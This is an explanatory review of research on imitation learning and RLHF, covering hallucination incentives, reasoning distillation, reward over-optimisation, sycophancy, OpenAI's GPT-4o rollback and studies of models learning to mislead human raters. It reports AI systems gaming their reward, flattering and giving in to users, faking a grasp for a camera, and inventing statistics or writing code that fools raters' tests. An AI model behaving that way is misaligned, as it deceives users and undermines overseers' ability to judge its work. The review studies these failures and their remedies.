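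Later work has tried to fit examples to what the model knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checks which claims in a demonstration the base model can consistently recall and rewrites the demonstration to match. This reduced hallucinations, but the answers covered fewer facts and the model refused more questions it could have answered. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead weights examples by how well the model knows them. It reports better use of "I don't know" at about the same accuracy as standard fine-tuning.

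### Why a guess can score better than "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would arise even if every training document were true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that wasn't in its training data.

To estimate how often this happens, they use a statistical rule associated with Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday drawn from the same source will be new. A model that has learned how often people state a date will tend to state one for a new birthday too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. They therefore expect the base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

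More generally, they show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They imagine using the model to classify statements, half of them true and half random errors, by checking whether it gives each one a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

$$\text{share of generated errors} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{share misclassified} - \frac{\text{number of valid responses}}{\text{number of possible errors}} - \delta$$

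The fraction is small for birthdays, which have hundreds of wrong answers and few valid ones. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text, and the standard loss keeps it small. A system that answered from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no such errors but would be badly calibrated as a model of human text. The result therefore applies to models that imitate text well, and doesn't prove that hallucinations are inevitable in finished chatbots.

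*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined a "fact" as anything the source documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something true that wasn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows "error" to mean a falsehood, but assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, with its mistakes, to produce more errors.

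Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average, which is never less than it would get for "I don't know". Someone who guesses 365 unknown birthdays will, on average, score one point more than someone who admits ignorance every time, and make 364 more false statements.

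They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the instructions. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should say "I don't know", while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points.

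Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception used a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. The arithmetic correctly shows an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination that incentive causes. Benchmark scores may influence training only indirectly, through developers' choices. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can create the incentive directly. If the program that checks answers rewards only correct final answers, guessing is also better than admitting ignorance during training.

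### Reasoning that models learned by copying

Since 2025, developers have shown that imitation can transfer real skill. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 to reason through problems at length, then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's solutions, using about 800,000 examples according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

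A persuasive style can't explain this result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using a program to check the final answer against the known solution. A student model that had learned only what a solution looks like would score close to zero.

It also took surprisingly little data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 of R1's solutions. The model then solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems (56.7%), up from 5 (16.7%). They got similar gains when they changed fewer than 5% of the model's parameters.

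They also tested which parts of the solutions mattered by damaging 4,618 correct solutions from another reasoning model in various ways and training a student model on each version. The solutions included a long section of working, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy write-up. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Solutions used for training | Average score |
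|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps of the working shuffled | 56.1% |
| All of the working deleted | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect. Structure clearly matters, since shuffling the steps removed the whole gain. But content mattered too, since correct solutions raised the score by only 9.6 points and wrong answers removed a third of that gain. Many solutions with a wrong final answer probably contain mostly correct steps. When no digit could be trusted, the student lost nearly all its ability. The original model could already solve most of the problems, and it seems to have learned from the solutions how to use that ability over a longer attempt. It already knew how to add, so it could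 ignore scattered wrong digits.

The experiment also produced an example of imitation without quality. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps, the student used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5%, lower than before training. When they removed every sentence with such words but left the solutions otherwise intact, the student still scored 63.0%.

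Other studies find that distilled models copy some of their teachers' habits without the purpose behind them. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), distilled students copied their teachers' long-windedness and needed about 2.4 times as much text per correct answer as they had before distillation.

A correct answer can also follow from faulty reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model on artificial school math problems where a program can check every step. The share of correct answers that had invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. Final-answer scores are therefore good evidence that a student model can solve problems, but weaker evidence that its written reasoning is sound.

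### Skills and facts

Higher scores don't show whether the student gained new knowledge or learned to use what it already knew. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with artificial tasks. The facts were entries in random tables that assign a digit to each pair of digits, so a student could learn them only by memorising them. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching order, which requires the student to retrieve an earlier result after working on something else.

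The experiments used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of a teacher model. Students with a skilled teacher solved 79.1% of problems with unfamiliar branching structures, compared with 0.7% when the teacher had no extra skill. When the teacher had extra factual knowledge, students correctly answered only 13.1% of single questions about those facts.

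The cause was largely the way they measured the difference between student and teacher. They used reverse KL, which weights each possible word by the student's own probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_w \pi_S(w)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(w)}{\pi_T(w)}$$

Reverse KL weights words by the student's probability, so it gives the student very little push towards the right digit if the student almost never produces it. Forward KL weights words by the teacher's probability instead, so it strongly pushes the student towards facts to which the teacher assigns high probability, even if the student has never produced them. Switching to forward KL largely restored the transfer of facts.

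Ordinary imitation corresponds to forward KL, because it trains on each word as often as the teacher writes it. It can therefore teach facts. Gekhman and colleagues' model also learned the new facts eventually, but this damaged its existing knowledge. These experiments suggest that reasoning skill transfers more easily than facts, at least when the student has already learned the facts it has to combine. Tang and Yang's teachers were copies of the student with extra training, which probably made them unusually easy to learn from.

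### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The main evidence was a model, also called LIMA, that became a competitive assistant after this later training used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In preference tests, the model did better than Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as much data, and its responses were at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time.

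In results published the same month, Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers rated their imitation models highly even though the models' factual knowledge had not improved. Preference tests can therefore make a change in style look like a gain in ability, so LIMA's scores couldn't show how much ability its 1,000 examples had brought out. Their finding doesn't refute the hypothesis, and they agreed that fine-tuning mostly helps a model draw on what it already knows.

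Later studies found that fine-tuning changes more than style. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on facts the model knew only unreliably gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for facts it knew perfectly. The questions had the same format in both cases, so the choice of facts affected how well the model used its knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated simple stylistic changes from the rest of what fine-tuned models had learned. The stylistic changes alone made a base model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully fine-tuned model on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, cites findings that the changes are concentrated in the first few words of a response and in words that mark its style.

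Part of the dispute is about definitions. If a model "has" an ability, critics such as Lambert expect a little fine-tuning to bring out all of it, yet performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a measurable quantity. They ask how long the shortest program would have to be to reach a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$, if the program can use a model with weights $\theta$:

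$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain training examples, a small set of changes to the weights or a carefully written prompt. Under the hypothesis, access to a pre-trained model makes many difficult tasks solvable with a short program. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached strong performance with a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph.

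Their results partly support both sides. A few kilobytes can't contain the rules of arithmetic and a working knowledge of English, so the model must have had these already. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pre-trained could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores, so post-training had made a lot of useful information accessible to short programs. Calling this change superficial is reasonable if it means that the ability was already present in some form, but misleading if it means that only the tone changed.

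DeepSeek's distilled models are consistent with this. Li and colleagues needed little data, which suggests that Qwen2.5 already contained most of the mathematical knowledge. But copying R1 brought out more ability in DeepSeek's student than reinforcement learning did in a model of the same size, so the copied solutions provided something valuable.

### When copying transfers substance

Imitation works best when the student model can already carry out most of the individual steps. Gudibande and colleagues tried to make models of up to 13 billion parameters match ChatGPT on everything, while Li and colleagues trained a stronger model to reason better about mathematics and programming. Even in 2023, imitation worked better on a narrow task with many similar examples.

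A demonstration is also more useful if it includes the work that led to the answer. Li and colleagues' students did worse than the original model when they learned only from the tidy write-ups. The food scientist's answer is a similar write-up. A longer version could include the possibilities the scientist considered and the reason reheating fails, which would give the model more to learn from.

A correct explanation may still be too hard for a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests this by showing the student the first part of a verified solution and measuring how often it can finish the problem. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) treats an explanation's content and its accessibility to the student separately, since an explanation in familiar wording can still contain an error. Students also have to recover from their own mistakes, which the teacher's solutions may never contain. Zhu,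 Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, therefore look for the point where a student goes wrong and choose the correct continuation whose next steps the student is most likely to be able to reproduce.

In mathematics, a program can also remove demonstrations with wrong answers and test whether the student has learned anything. For advice about leftover rice, both tasks require people who know the subject. Without them, raters may give the same score to a model that has learned about the toxin and one that has learned only to sound like a food scientist.

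## Learning to win approval through surface features

In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot hand appeared to grasp an object but had only moved in front of the camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth.

The false grasp did not require an intention to deceive. Early in training the hand moved more or less at random, and some clips presumably showed it in front of the object. If people picked those clips slightly more often, the reward model would have learned to score that position higher, and reinforcement learning would have made it more common. A chatbot can similarly win approval with longer answers, tidier layout, a more confident tone or agreement with the user.

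### How a small advantage grows

Suppose raters compare equally good answers, one confident and one hesitant, and pick the confident one 56% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the confident answer a reward advantage of $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24. If the starting policy sounds confident in half of its answers, the optimal policy sounds confident in 56% with $\beta = 1$, 77% with $\beta = 0.2$ and 92% with $\beta = 0.1$.

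Training makes responses more confident in small steps. Each update makes responses more probable if they scored above average, and confident responses are slightly overrepresented among these. The next batch therefore contains more confident responses, which have the same advantage again, even though confidence adds nothing to quality. A mistake can cancel the advantage if raters notice it and it lowers the response's score by more than 0.24 points, but a mistake that raters overlook doesn't affect the score.

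### When more training makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far this process can go before quality falls. Their "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked both scores. They expressed the distance between the trained policy and the starting one as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

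$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how much quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Both depend on the reward model. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence ($d^2$) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5.00 | 25.0 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 |
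| 10.00 | 100.0 | −1.51 |

The true reward peaks where its slope, $a - b - b\log d$, equals zero. At that point, $d = e^{a/b - 1} = 2.72$ and the true reward is $b \times d = 1.36$. A typical response from the trained policy is then about 1,600 times as likely as it was at the start, or about 8% more likely per word for a 100-word response. By $d = 7.39$, the true reward has fallen back to its starting value. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watches only that score would see steady progress.

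Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. Reducing $b$ to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to $d = 4.48$ and raises it to 1.79. The policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, as their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If those errors vary as much as true quality does, a response that scores two points above average will still be better, though by only one point on average. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give points for length, and the policy may then write answers much longer than any in those comparisons.

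The curve does not measure mistakes by the raters themselves. The experiment compared the proxy only with the gold model that supplied its labels, so errors in the gold model's scores would not have appeared as a loss of quality. The people who thought the hand was holding the object made this kind of mistake.

Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than it supports this exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's comparisons are used to measure quality, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well.

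Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They derived a limit on the improvement in true reward that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the improvement is proportional to this limit, increasing the data from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the best achievable improvement by only 41%, and doubles the KL divergence worth allowing. A developer with little data should therefore stop early.

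They tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest proxy, while $M$ itself explained 57%. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well as its square root, so the results clearly show diminishing returns but don't firmly establish the square-root form. The experiments selected or reweighted responses that a model had already written, without training a policy or asking people to judge the responses.

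### Length and layout

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of RLHF's apparent improvement comes from longer answers. They trained one reward model on human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. When they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

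The researchers sorted answers into narrow length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band, which separated the effect of length from other changes. The overall score had risen by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points, or 2%, remained among answers of similar length. The share that remained was 27% for a set of multi-turn conversations and 53% for technical questions. Answers to the technical questions were already close to the length limit, so there was less room to raise their scores by making them longer.

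They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only on how close they were to a target length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF.

Length alone probably doesn't explain this result. When the researchers instead picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the simulated raters preferred it only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than those from the policy trained on length (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add more descriptive content to make its answers longer. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful, although raters differ in how much detail they want. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are of historical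 interest, but comparing answers within length bands is still a good way to check what a policy has learned from a reward model.

The evidence on layout is less direct. Crowd workers rated Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models highly. These models had learned to use more lists, but their tone had changed too, so the experiment can't show how much the lists contributed to the ratings. Features that occur together are also hard for a reward model to separate. If thorough answers in its training data often have headings, it may reward the headings themselves, and the policy can then add headings to an answer that isn't thorough.

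### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how raters judge accuracy. They added hidden instructions that made models sound authoritative or cautious. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality, another marked specific errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. These answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. A model trained on these ratings would lose points for a cautious tone even when caution had made its answers more accurate.

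Overall ratings didn't correct for this. In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but this doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may sound more confident.

The evidence about trained policies is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The two models also differed in developer, size and training data, whereas Singhal and colleagues compared the same model before and after RLHF. Command's results do suggest that a model can earn good ratings while sounding less assertive.

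### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

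They analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to see whether ratings encouraged this. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The raters also favoured truthful responses. All else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of winning by up to about six percentage points, which is where the 56% in the example about confidence comes from.

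Sharma and colleagues also optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because agreement was only one of several features that raised a response's score. In another test, they used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers, but first added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. This produced more truthful choices, so the reward model could identify better answers than its ordinary scores selected.

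More recent open models still give in to objections. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Versions with only pre-training largely did not abandon their answers when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

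This links the behaviour to later training but doesn't show that human ratings caused it, because that training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimisation. Part of the difference may also arise because a model that has only been pre-trained hasn't learned to respond to complaints as an assistant.

Some apparent sycophancy may also be reasonable, since a user who objects may know more than the model. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that researchers have not tested how people perceive seemingly sycophantic responses, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related concepts. These concerns matter less for tests like the one by Sharma and colleagues, in which the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

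### Why optimisation can increase sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, the change in the rate of agreement on a prompt is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

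where the covariance and the average are taken over responses from the starting policy. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. With a large $\beta$, this is nearly the same as having a higher average score.

Suppose a user writes, "Reheating rice kills anything in it, right?" The starting model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.5 points more than corrections. The trained policy agrees 54% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

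Shapira and colleagues argue that a model confident in its own knowledge is protected because it starts out almost never agreeing with the false belief. But this protection weakens as $\beta$ falls. If the starting model agreed in only one of 1,000 answers, the rate of agreement after training would be 0.3% with $\beta = 0.5$ but 13% with $\beta = 0.1$.

A reward model that favours honesty on average can make a policy less sycophantic under weak optimisation but more sycophantic under strong optimisation. Suppose half of the starting model's responses agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score 0 and the other 5% are unusually charming and score 2, so agreeing responses average only 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the rate of agreement falls from 50% to 33%. With $\beta = 0.1$, which allows stronger optimisation, it rises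 to 99.9% because the policy concentrates on the few responses with the highest score.

Shapira and colleagues trace differences in average score back to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses have a higher average score exactly when the following quantity, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, is positive:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{rater picks the agreeing response})}{P(\text{rater picks the correction})}\right]$$

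Corrections can score higher on average even when most raters prefer agreement on most pairs, because a few flagrant agreeing responses that almost everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, $B$ is about −0.09, which favors corrections.

Raters may favour agreement with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

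Their experiments tested reward models instead of raters. Each prompt combined a factual question with a user's wrong suggestion or an objection. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but endorsements scored higher on roughly 30–40%, where the scores would encourage the error.

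A reward model then chose the best of a growing number of ordinary responses. Sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO than before. These results are good evidence that biased scores lead to biased behaviour. They don't show that raters caused the bias in those reward models, because the experiments did not measure the raters' preferences.

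### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

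This explanation is plausible and fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion, because people who click a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own messages. However, OpenAI did not publish tests that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

The problem was hard to catch before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training rewards answers for pleasing users, the resulting model is likely to do well in a trial that also measures whether users are pleased.

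On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

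*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both could be right if developers use the ratings to find bad answers for people to investigate, rather than as a reward to maximise.

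### Correcting one feature at a time

Developers can try to remove a feature's advantage from the training data, the reward model or the reward itself. Singhal and colleagues tried all three for length. When they balanced the human comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's correlation with length disappeared. But its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little besides length. Their most successful change to reward model training halved the correlation, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy.

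Subtracting points for length during reinforcement learning worked in only one of the three settings, multi-turn conversations. There, average length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, and simulated raters preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 44% of the time. In the other two settings, the policy's score did not improve. Rescaling the rewards did better on open-ended questions. It cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens, and simulated raters judged the shorter answers almost as good, so evidently much of the extra length had been unnecessary.

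Whether correcting one feature makes another worse depends partly on when training stops. Suppose confidence and agreement each add 0.24 points, and each appears independently in half of the starting model's answers. With $\beta = 0.2$, training raises both to 77%. If developers remove the points for agreement and keep $\beta$ the same, confidence still ends at 77%. But if they train until the policy is as far from its starting point as before, confidence rises to 87%, because it now accounts for all of the movement.

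Experiments on DPO-like methods are consistent with this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The policy may have begun exploiting something else, but this result doesn't show what.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

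$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

If every agreeing response scores 0.5 points above every correction, the penalty is exactly 0.5. The resulting policy is provably as close to the ordinary RLHF policy as it can be without agreeing more often than the starting model did. The penalty therefore prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there.

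They have not tested this minimal penalty, although they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge that the user's belief is false. A policy optimised against an imperfect detector could learn to endorse the belief indirectly, for example by presenting only evidence that supports it.

A single detector may also miss some forms of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations where a user pressures the model. The responses looked so similar that a classifier reading the text identified the kind only 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds depended on different processes inside the model. Suppressing one process might therefore leave the others active.

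Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, without having to guess the next feature. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, using two stages instead of one would raise the reward at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 2.30. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage. Fresh comparisons help only with flaws that raters can see. Without the white lines that the researchers added, raters making more comparisons from the same camera angle would probably have kept rewarding the robot hand's false grasp.

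## Whether raters are misled, and what helps them judge

A reward based on ratings favours answers that convince raters, even when those answers are wrong. If training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing but no less common, people will judge its answers less accurately than they did before training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens.

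### Wrong answers that raters accept

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. In both tasks, the researchers could check whether raters were right. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each QuALITY question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

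Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 on 531 example arguments and DeepSeek-Coder on about 2,100 example programs, then optimised both with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about such questions and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

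The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program that passed its problem's two easiest tests. This rule imitated the programmers in their pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

To judge the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had dropped ten candidates from each group after a trial round, for reasons such as agreeing with every argument. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, and could run their own tests on the programs. They earned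 more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
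| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly increased in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their errors were. In the first experiment, raters judged the trained model's output less accurately than chance.

Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before training, and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question experiments and 90% in the programming one, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people. With only ten programming raters, however, the last result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

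The trained model argued consistently for one answer, while the original sometimes switched sides halfway through. The trained model also made up more plausible evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the slips that raters looked for first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the original model's program failed the first test the rater wrote but passed 58.3% of the APPS tests.

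### Missing passages

The main objection to this experiment is about how the models were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the work and found several faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

The reward model for the questions received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so it could assess how right the argument sounded but could not check the answer. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and it classified the text as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions. A policy in this position can rarely earn a higher reward by working out the answer. In their reproduction,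 the trained models repeated the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which could partly explain why raters found them hard to read.

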